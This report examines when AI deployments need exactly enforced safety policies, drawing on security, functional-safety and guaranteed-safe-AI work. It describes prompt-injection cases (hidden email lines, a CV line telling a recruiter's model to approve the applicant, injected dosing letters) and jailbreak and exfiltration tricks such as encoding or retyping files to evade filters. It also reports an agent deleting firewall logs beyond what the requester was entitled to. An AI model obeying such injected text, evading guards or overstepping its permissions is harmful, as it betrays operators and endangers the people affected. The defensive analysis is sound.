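# Deciding where a deployed AI model must be guaranteed to follow a safety policy

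## What it means to guarantee a safety policy

Companies use large language models to answer customers, write software and handle correspondence, and they set rules for these models, such as a ban on disclosing private records or a limit on payments. To enforce the rules, they rely mostly on training the model to refuse requests that would break them and on filters that inspect its inputs and outputs. These methods work most of the time, which is enough for many uses. For other uses, an operator may want a guarantee that the system cannot break a rule at all. It is hard to say which uses those are and whether anyone can provide such a guarantee.

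A law firm might give its staff an email assistant that reads the inbox, opens documents, drafts replies and sends them. The firm might set two rules for the assistant: never send a client file outside the firm, and never give harmful advice.

Ordinary program code can enforce the rule about client files. The model can send a message only through a mail program. Before that program sends anything, a few lines of code look up where the attachment came from and compare every recipient's address with the firm's own domain. If the attachment is a client file and any address is outside that domain, the code blocks the message. The check gives the same result even if the model has misread an instruction or a criminal has tricked it.

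Nothing like that works for harmful advice. Whether the sentence "you can leave that letter unanswered" does harm depends on the letter, any deadline in it, and what the reader does next. A person or another model has to judge the message, and either can be wrong.

Even the rule about files can fail, because an assistant that has opened a client file can retype the contents into the body of a message, leaving no attachment for the code to find. A filter that searches the body for matching text will not prevent this. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a model that follows instructions can also disguise its output, for instance by shifting every letter three places in the alphabet, and a recipient who knows the method can easily read it. The firm can restore its guarantee with a stricter rule. Once the assistant has opened anything in a client folder,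 it may write only to addresses inside the firm until someone starts a fresh session with an empty memory. Code can check this rule because it depends only on which files the assistant opened and which addresses it wrote to. However, the rule also prevents the assistant from sending a client her own file.

### Policies, guards and monitors

A safety policy states what a deployed system must not output or do. The deployment setting is the model together with its users, data, tools and permissions, and the people its actions affect, so the same model used in a law firm and in a school is in two settings. A guard inspects an output before delivery and blocks or passes it. A monitor receives each action of a running system and can stop the action before it takes effect.

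*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines these notions mathematically. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that returns a verdict on each output. A guard is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks every output is sound. A monitor has to judge sequences of actions. For example, a policy may permit opening a client file and permit writing to an outside address, but forbid doing the first and then the second.

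Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists when the policy names particular actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. They also prove that for many policies about meaning, no exact guard exists if the model can produce any text. Calling the guard a monitor does not make the rule on harmful advice exactly enforceable, because although sending is an action, the harm lies in the words, and the monitor would have to judge them before letting them through.

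A rule that ordinary code enforces, such as the address check, is a symbolic guardrail. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for using such rules in agents, which are models that act by calling tools. According to the paper, most existing agent benchmarks state no verifiable safety requirement, but when they do, simple code can often enforce it without making the agent less useful. Some requirements still depend on a model's judgement, and for those the operator falls back on best-effort filtering, which uses training, classifiers or model judges to reduce violations but doesn't rule them out.

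### Three strengths of assurance

Suppose a supplier tests its harmful-advice filter on a collection of bad emails and reports that the filter caught 98 per cent of them. This measured success rate describes the filter's performance on those emails, and how well it predicts performance on the firm's emails next month depends on how the supplier chose the collection. Computer security researchers have long discussed the limits of such evidence. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems to test them. Their results depended heavily on the team's skill, and a team's failure to get in showed only that the system's security was unknown.

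With more care, the firm can bound the failure rate. Suppose it draws 3,000 messages at random from the assistant's ordinary traffic and expert reviewers find no violations. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* passes about one in a thousand. The firm can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one message in a thousand breaks the policy. An assistant that sends 10,000 messages a month might still break it nearly ten times. Nobody would mind if those violations were clumsy advice about office parking, but ten leaked client files could put the firm out of business.

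The bound also assumes that future messages resemble the sample, but an attacker will deliberately send messages that don't. Amer and colleagues give a formula for the minimum expected loss. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that follows. If no outcome counts as a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the guard's average error. For example, if one message in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and a leak costs £1 million, the firm should expect to lose at least £50 per message. A filter that is nearly perfect on ordinary mail does not lower that figure unless it also lowers σ.

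In this report, "guarantee" means only the strongest assurance, which is exact enforcement under stated assumptions. A violation cannot happen as long as those assumptions hold. The literature uses its terms more loosely. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime checks on agents, uses "certified" both for enforcement on every run and for a bound on risk under explicit statistical assumptions. Its enforcement on every run is also relative to fixed tests, some of which are themselves uncertain. Code can determine whether an address ends in the firm's domain, but according to the paper, only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. A mechanism that blocks every message the judge flags enforces the judge's verdicts exactly, including the mistaken ones, so a vendor could truthfully describe it as exact.

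For such policies, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing the word "never" with a tolerated error rate, and stating the pattern of use and the adversary for which that rate should hold. This seems right, and it would make the claims in many published safety policies much more modest.

### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee covers only the policy as written. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorising agents' tool calls and a partly verified program that checks them, explains how harm can occur even when the mechanism works perfectly. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's author left out. If an attacker has tampered with the address directory, the directory can return a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly. A similar failure could occur at the law firm if somebody had once added an outside barrister to an internal mailing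 list. Every address on the message would end in the firm's domain, but the file would still reach the barrister.

A guarantee depends on its assumptions as much as on its rule. *Agenra*'s formal results cover one tool call at a time and assume that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which approved calls reach the tools. In the prototype, the boundary between agent and monitor does not hold against arbitrary Python code, so the paper's claims do not cover an agent that is free to run such code. An engineer can check whether a given installation meets these conditions.

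Perfect compliance can also cause harm. Under the blunt rule, the assistant will refuse to send a client's papers to the court an hour before a deadline. Amer and colleagues argue that a guard that errs on the side of blocking may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needed, so withholding information can't be assumed in advance to be harmless. They acknowledge that they offer no case in which a filter did this. Still, because compliance can cause harm, a firm that has proved its assistant complies with its policy has not yet shown that the assistant is safe.

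### The reference monitor

Anderson's report gave computer security a description of what a mechanism must be like to enforce a policy. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it had protected its machines mainly by keeping outsiders away, which doesn't stop a malicious user who is allowed to log on. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

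The mechanism has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must run on every access. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. Anderson used these requirements to explain why a Honeywell system of the day failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Even if we count the operating system as the checking mechanism during that time, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

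The same requirements apply to the law firm's two rules. The code for an address check fits on a page, so it is small enough to analyse completely. The check runs on every message if the assistant has no other way to send information out, so the firm's engineers must also look at calendar invitations, shared links and any web tool that can upload a document. It is tamper-proof if the assistant cannot edit the code or the directory. A model that judges whether advice is harmful can also run on every message, out of the assistant's reach, but it consists of billions of numerical weights whose combined behaviour nobody can yet analyse completely. It therefore fails the size requirement, and the firm has no basis for calling its verdicts guaranteed.

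Anderson also noted that the concept assumes that the system knows who its users are, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. A thief who has a partner's password, for example, can get past the address check without tampering with it.

*Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using a monitor on the host machine that every event passes through in both directions. The paper also describes where the idea fits poorly. Whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. In such cases, a monitor that can only allow or block actions will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. For example, if a lawyer asks the assistant to "send this to the usual people", a table of permissions doesn't settle who should receive it.

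### Why the model cannot keep the rule by itself

Simply telling a model the rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, because attackers can get it to break them in two ways. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's policy. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in a model's input and that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its operator or user. In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article published by Microsoft, Ho describes a jailbreak in which a customer coaxes a service tool into producing offensive content, and a prompt injection in which an email assistant obeys a hidden prompt and reveals confidential data. At the law firm, the person attempting a jailbreak is an employee, but a prompt injection can come from a stranger with no account there, who sends an email with a line in white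 type asking for a client's file.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. He compares it with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the firm's instructions, the lawyer's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions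 in the email. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a cure like the one for databases, though he presents this as his expert judgement and not as a proof.

He advises putting the effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Microsoft (2025) describes using hardened instructions and detection tools, which work with some probability, alongside deterministic blocking, which covers only known methods of smuggling data out.

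Practitioners came to this view after seeing safeguards fail. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, the year chatbots reached a mass public. Over the next two years, researchers got forbidden answers from leading models by encoding the request, translating it into a language that safety training had barely covered, or asking the model to play a character. Similar tricks worked on filters built from a second model. Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should treat the matter as a security problem rather than a machine-learning problem that a better detector would solve. Security engineers are used to problems they cannot fully solve, and they respond by deciding which users and sources to trust and restricting what the rest can reach.

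### Whether a setting needs a guarantee, and whether it can have one

Whether a setting needs a guarantee and whether one is available are separate questions, but people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. The need depends on factors such as how bad a violation would be, who might try to cause one, how capable the model is and what the law requires. Availability depends on whether code can check the policy and whether the checking mechanism controls every route to the harm.

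Whether a deployment needs a guarantee is a separate question from whether it can get one. A choir that uses an email assistant for its newsletter could install the law firm's address check in an afternoon, but has little reason to. A helpline that lets an assistant answer people in crisis has strong reason to want a guarantee against harmful advice, even though no such guarantee exists and an address check would not provide one. On security, David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all mitigation, it may not be a good use for a language model.

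The helpline's one other option is to change the setting until a guarantee becomes available. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme form, in which the system may return only outputs from a list approved in advance. Clinicians would write the replies, the model would choose among them, and code could verify that no other reply was sent. The guarantee would cover only the wording of the replies, so the model could still pick the wrong one for the person who had written in.

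## Deciding by how severe a failure would be

Engineers who design aircraft controls, railway signals and chemical plants decide how much assurance a system needs based on how much harm its failure would do. A fault in a flight computer can kill everyone on board, so regulators make the manufacturer show that such a fault will almost never occur, while nobody requires similar proof from the developer of a music app that might recommend a bad song. An operator who applied this reasoning to a language model would accept ordinary filtering for most uses and require stronger assurance where a single violation could kill or ruin somebody.

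*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. It calls a system "assured" if people have good reason to believe that it will not cause a certain harm, or will do so very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to do its job). Risk combines how bad a harm is with how often it happens. Engineers can seldom make a death less bad, so they limit how often the system causes one, and they set a lower limit for a worse harm.

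### Hazard analysis

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for possible harms. Suppose a clinic treats rheumatoid arthritis with methotrexate, which these patients take once a week. People have died after taking it every day by mistake. The clinic wants a language model to read each patient's record and propose a dose, which will go straight to the dispensary's computer.

The analysts first name the loss, which is the outcome the clinic wants to prevent, in this case a patient's death from an overdose. They then name the hazard, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a potential source of harm. At the clinic, the hazard is an order for a lethal amount in the dispensary's computer. Nobody has been harmed yet, and someone can still cancel the order.

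Next, the analysts work out how the model could create the hazard. They can use an established method called HAZOP, which provides prompts such as what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may require new prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". If the model's proposal is absent, the patient waits a day for treatment. A wrong proposal might read "daily" instead of "weekly". The model could also lie by citing a normal result from a kidney test that nobody carried out, which might persuade a doctor to approve a dose that the patient's kidneys cannot clear.

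The analysts then rate the severity of the loss, which at the clinic is the highest possible. Next, they estimate exposure, which is how often people are in a situation where the failure could hurt them. At the clinic, this happens with every methotrexate order. Finally, they estimate the chance that somebody prevents the harm in time. A pharmacist might question the order, or the patient might remember that she has always taken her tablets on Mondays.

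Analysts can easily draw the boundary of the system too tightly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs, in which Jatho and colleagues found hazards that nobody had recognised. These hazards arose from the way the technology fitted into the institutions and people around it.

Once the clinic knows its hazards, it tries to remove them. It could, for instance, bar the model from handling methotrexate. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers reduce a risk only when they cannot eliminate the hazard, and that a named risk owner must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK, the owner has to bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. A safeguard can also create new hazards. Doctors prescribe far larger doses of methotrexate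 for cancer than for arthritis, so a limit designed for arthritis could block a patient's chemotherapy.

### Turning severity into a failure rate

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), a rating of how much assurance the function needs. One example of a safety function is a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers first decide how often they can tolerate the accident that the function is meant to prevent, then estimate how often it would happen without the function. The ratio between these figures determines how reliable the function must be. For functions that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels are as follows.

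| Level | Average probability that the function fails when needed | Failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that act more often or run continuously, the standard instead uses dangerous failures per hour. The range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

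None of these levels guarantees exact enforcement, since even SIL 4 permits some failures. The figures also suit valves and relays better than software. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a program fails when an input triggers a mistake in its design, and it fails the same way every time that input recurs. For software, the standard therefore sets out design and checking methods that become stricter as the level rises, rather than requiring a measured failure rate.

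ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, bases its safety levels directly on the ratings in the hazard analysis. Engineers rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill). They rate exposure from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that take up more than about a tenth of driving time. They rate controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm. A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or "quality management", which requires no special safety measures.

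For ratings of 1 and above, the table is equivalent to adding the ratings together. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives quality management. If a car's steering could lock at motorway speed, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which total 10, so the steering needs level D. If the same fault could occur only in a situation that takes up less than 1 per cent of driving time, exposure falls to E2 and the requirement falls to B. Severity carries great weight in these standards, but it never determines the requirement alone. Even a fault that can kill may need only quality management if the dangerous situation is very rare and nearly every driver could cope with it.

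### The clinic with and without a pharmacist

Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 methotrexate orders a year and the model proposes a lethal overdose in one of every 2,000 orders. With no other safeguard, a patient would receive a lethal order about once every two years. The clinic decides it can tolerate one such order in 1,000 years. These figures are invented, but a safety engineer would use the same method.

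The clinic considers a hard dose limit. Before the dispensary's computer releases an order for an arthritis patient, a few lines of code would add up the methotrexate the patient would receive in any seven days and block the order if the total exceeds 25 milligrams. If the model turned a weekly dose of 15 milligrams into a daily one, the total would be 105 milligrams and the code would block the order. To cut lethal orders from one every two years to one every 1,000 years, the clinic needs a limit that fails no more than once in 500 times, which puts the limit in SIL 2.

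If a pharmacist also checks every order and catches 95 per cent of the lethal ones, she alone reduces the rate to one lethal order in 40 years. The dose limit then has to stop at least 24 of every 25 lethal orders she misses, so SIL 1 is enough. On the scale for cars, the pharmacist would improve controllability from C3 to C2, which also lowers the requirement by one level.

However, the calculation assumes that the pharmacist stays alert. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. After a year of sensible proposals, the pharmacist might catch only half of the lethal ones. The clinic could then allow the limit to fail at most once in 250 times, so it would need SIL 2 again even though the software hadn't changed. An operator who counts on human review to lower the requirement should keep measuring how well the reviewers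 do, perhaps by inserting false orders.

The dose limit also protects against only one kind of mistake. A dose of 15 milligrams passes the check but can poison a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the code works and the record gives the right diagnosis, the clinic can guarantee that no arthritis patient receives an order for more than 25 milligrams a week. It still depends on the model and the pharmacist to prevent harmful doses within that limit.

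An engineer can calculate the dose limit needed to meet a target failure rate, but someone has to choose the target. That choice depends on how widely the model is used. One lethal order in 1,000 years may seem cautious for a single clinic, but 1,000 clinics with the same system should expect about one such order a year between them. The public may also forgive a machine less readily than a person. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where road accidents kill about 3,200 people a year.

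### Building around an untrusted component

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale for the assurance that different harms require. Weak assurance allows one failure in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and the strong assurance required for fatal aircraft accidents one in a billion. For threats to human existence, they suggest one in a trillion. They call these figures speculative, but the level required affects how engineers have to work. Testing alone could confirm the aircraft figure only after more than 100,000 years of operation, so engineers must also understand the design well enough to be confident that it has few or no faults. For the most critical aircraft software, establishing that confidence typically costs more than writing the software.

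Engineers cannot examine a neural network in this way, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design they could check step by step. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the strongest assurance must come from another part of the system. They criticise AI developers who speak of existential risk but offer evidence from red teams, groups of testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint, arguing that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

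For a system with a specific job, Bloomfield and Rushby would place little or no trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler components. Engineers would first identify the hazards of the job, then use conventional methods to build a guard outside the AI component that checks its proposed actions and overrides the dangerous ones. The guard needs information about the current state of its surroundings and the rules by which they behave. Keeping a drone within a certain area is an easy case, because ordinary navigation equipment can supply the drone's position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, however badly the AI flies. The clinic's dose limit works in the same way, with the patient's record in place of the navigation equipment.

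The approach becomes much weaker when the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, something else and unknown, so it never predicted her path. Even if a guard had applied perfect braking rules, the car could still have hit her if the guard relied on the same software.

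The clinic could run into this problem without noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby report that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody spoke, which can put wrong drugs on a patient's list. If the clinic's doctors dictate their notes to such a system and it enters "leukaemia" where the doctor said "arthritis", the dose check will apply the limit for cancer patients. The code that checks the dose is conventional, but its information about the patient comes from a model.

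Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting other layers in front of a simple guard that would intervene too often or too abruptly. A nuclear power station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that nudges the plant back when it drifts towards danger, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to provide the assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. At the clinic, a second model could review the proposals and send odd ones back before they reach the dose-limit check.

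Multiplying the failure rates of such layers gives the rate at which they fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 times would both fail together once in 100 million times. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some cases are difficult for every system, and that nobody has a feasible way to confirm that failures are independent. The second model might well misread the same ambiguous note. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that different systems checking each other can give modest assurance, but they rely on the conventional guard for strong assurance.

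General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly. Engineers can list the hazards of a dosing system because they know what it is for, but they cannot for a model that people might ask about anything. A guard that enforced general principles, such as avoiding harm, would itself need AI to apply them, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect only weak assurance from such guards. Where some failures are tolerable, they advise preparing to detect and recover from them, but they say this does not directly help with systems too important to fail. Their method therefore offers little to a crisis helpline unless the helpline restricts what the model can do.

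### Standards for AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The dose limit is a conventional safety function. If the clinic let a second model decide which orders to block, it would be using AI inside the safety function, which is much harder to justify.

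Nemko, a testing and certification company, explains that TR 5469 gives information and good practice but imposes no requirements. A clinic that follows TR 5469 can therefore show that it considered the right questions, but it cannot claim on that basis to have met a required level of safety. The planned successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC (2024) registered a project for Part 1, on requirements, in May 2024, and its *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes guidance on the same uses of AI.

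### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect AI systems to become at least as critical to safety as aircraft and nuclear power stations. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to demonstrate safety with a quantitative guarantee, rather than only put a guard around an untrusted component. They use "guarantee" more broadly than exact enforcement, to include either a proof that the system always meets its specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

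The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then either proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification or puts a bound on the probability that it does.

At the clinic, the world model could describe how a patient's blood level of methotrexate depends on dose, weight and kidney function, with a range for each uncertain quantity. The specification could require the chance of a toxic concentration to stay below one in a million. For every dose the language model proposed, the verifier would calculate an upper limit on that chance and release the order only if the limit was below one in a million. Unlike the 25-milligram rule, which checks only the order,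 this check would account for the dose's effect on the patient, so it would stop an ordinary dose from reaching someone with failing kidneys.

The argument for this approach is that a proof covers cases no tester thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A proof also requires the developer to write down its assumptions, so a regulator can dispute them. The proof can be complex, because another AI system could find it and a program of a few hundred lines could check it. Such a checker would meet Anderson's size requirement.

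The approach is most convincing where the harm is severe but the task is narrow. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines for making DNA that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The rule would refer to particular sequences, and only the machine would have to follow it. An operator might be able to guarantee this long before anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a general assistant.

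Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a medical diagnosis agent shows how much harder a broad task is. Its specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and its world model covers the human body and outside causes of disease. Nobody could hand that specification to a verifier as it stands. They say that some of their examples are ambitious and not yet realised. They also acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to discover by observation.

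Critics object that open-ended settings are too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust definition of harmful advice, for example, would need a very detailed world model. They suggest that the world model could define a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier would then have to show that the safety specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This works when the set is small, but if it included everything a distressed person might do after reading a message, the verifier could approve hardly any messages.

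One of their replies to the general objection is that the world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is reasonable, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error rate of one in a million and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is still 99.9 per cent. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, it is only about 37 per cent.

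They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier has to rule out every route that leads to harm, while a planner needs to find only one that works. The argument also barely applies to a helpline, where a weak model could do serious harm just by misunderstanding somebody.

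Finally, they point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They are right, but stating the assumptions does not help where nobody can write an adequate world model, as may be true of a crisis helpline.

Since 2024, developers have built systems closer to the narrow version. The program in *Agenra* that checks tool calls has a specification and a way to check it. It doesn't need a detailed world model because its rules concern the calls themselves, not what happens afterwards. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has funded research towards the full approach under the name Safeguarded AI. In a June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still described proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative, which remains a fair description for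 open-ended uses.

### Failures that somebody causes on purpose

The calculations for the clinic assumed that the model proposes a lethal overdose once in 2,000 orders, averaged over ordinary records. Suppose that patients can upload letters from their previous doctors, and somebody hides a prompt injection in one, a line telling the model to write the dose as a daily one. If the injection works, the model may propose an overdose for every patient whose file contains such a letter. The old average is no help in estimating how many of these overdoses there will be.

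An attacker makes the other estimates unreliable too. The pharmacist catches 95 per cent of honest mistakes, but an attacker can make the model add that a consultant has approved the unusual dose. A second model that reviews the first may follow the same hidden line and fail with it. Exposure ratings estimate how often dangerous situations arise by chance, but an attacker can choose the patient and the day. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an adversary may be better than the developer's testers at finding dangerous inputs.

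The severity rating still holds, since a patient's death is just as bad whoever caused it. The dose limit also holds if the attacker cannot alter its code or the diagnosis it relies on, although the attacker could still use a dose below 25 milligrams to harm a patient with failing kidneys. So the clinic can use a severity analysis to identify the outcomes it most needs to prevent, but not to estimate how likely an attack is. A simple guard can prevent some of those outcomes even under attack.

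Engineers have traditionally handled deliberate harm separately from accidental failure. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, have historically belonged to a different field from the corresponding arguments about security. Bloomfield and Rushby treat safety and security together for most purposes, but they list exposure to security threats among the things to check before relying on a system's past record. The clinic's log of past errors won't help much with that check, so the clinic needs to ask who might want to harm a patient and whether that person could get a letter into the file.

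## Deciding by who could attack and what they could reach

Attackers deliberately look for inputs that make software fail, so security engineers judge how much protection a system needs by asking who might attack it and what they could gain. For a language model, this approach calls for a guarantee where someone with a motive can influence what the model reads and the model can reach something valuable. The danger is greatest when an assistant both reads strangers' emails and can move money. A thief would gain very little if the assistant could only sort those emails into folders, and would find it hard to influence an assistant that could move money but read only instructions typed by two people in the finance office.

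Engineers call the underlying weakness a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions he lacks. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview. The applicant cannot log in to the recruiter's system, but the model acts on his text. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

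Developers can overlook this danger if they think of attacks on models only as jailbreaks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says that many people take "prompt injection", a term he coined, to mean any trick that makes a model say something embarrassing. They then ignore the problem, because a chatbot that recites a napalm recipe embarrasses its vendor and not them. But when a stranger uses an email to take over a company's assistant, the company and its customers bear the loss.

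### Mapping the system

Engineers build a threat model to work out who could attack a system and how. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, divides the work into four steps. The engineers describe the system, look for ways it could fail, choose countermeasures, and check whether those are adequate.

Engineers have to describe a particular product, because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that research on attacking language models has too often tested them against abstract ethical principles. They want testers to start from what a given product must not do and what real attackers might try. A brainstorming tool for crime novelists may need to describe a murder, while a maths tutor for children does not.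 A model that is safe on its own can also become dangerous once a developer connects it to a payment service.

Suppose a construction company gives an agent control of its accounts mailbox, which receives a million emails a year. The agent answers suppliers' questions, compares each invoice with the purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy) and pays the invoice through the bank. It can also edit the supplier register, which holds every supplier's bank account number.

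The engineers first list the assets worth protecting, which are the money, the register, and the mailbox. Anyone who can change an account number in the register can redirect the next payment. The mailbox contains confidential prices, and suppliers trust messages that come from its address.

Next, the engineers draw the data flows. Emails, staff instructions, purchase orders and register entries go into the model, and replies, payments and changes to the register come out. They then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. One boundary is where outside email enters the mailbox, since anyone can send email there.

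Engineers cannot enforce a safety policy at the boundary between the model and the text it reads, because a language model does not separate data from instructions. Once the model has read a stranger's email, they have to treat everything it produces as if the stranger might have written it. They can enforce the policy between the model and its tools, where ordinary code can, for example, inspect each payment before it reaches the bank.

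### Who might attack

According to Wang and colleagues, a realistic threat model should specify whether the attackers include users or are only outsiders whose material the AI model reads. It should also specify the attackers' goals, number and computing power, and whether they know which AI model they are attacking, can examine its inner workings, and can keep trying.

At the construction company, the most likely attacker is a criminal who wants money and can send email. He needs little computing power and cannot see inside the system, but he learns something from every reply. If he discovers that the company uses a model anyone can rent, he can also practice his attack on it without the company noticing. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers cannot query a deployed product without limit, because the operator can ban them or patch the weakness. This limit protects a mailbox less than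 it protects a service with registered accounts, because a new email address is free.

A genuine supplier might try to get an invoice paid twice. He already has an entry in the register and knows what the company's purchase orders look like. An accounts clerk can instruct the agent directly and knows which payments nobody reviews. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar insider. In its example, a company lets an agent install security updates on its computers and gives it broad access to their files. An employee outside the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the employee had no right to delete them.

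### Routes of attack

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 as a checklist of what can go wrong at each data flow and trust boundary. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example at the construction company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A criminal writes in the name of a known supplier |
| Tampering | Alters data or code | An email gets the agent to overwrite an account number |
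| Repudiation | Denies having done something | A clerk has the agent pay a friend, and the log names only the agent |
| Information disclosure | Obtains secrets | A hidden line gets the agent to send a rival's prices to a bidder |
| Denial of service | Stops the system working | Thousands of junk invoices delay the real payments |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers he should not have | A stranger who may only send email gets the agent to make a payment |

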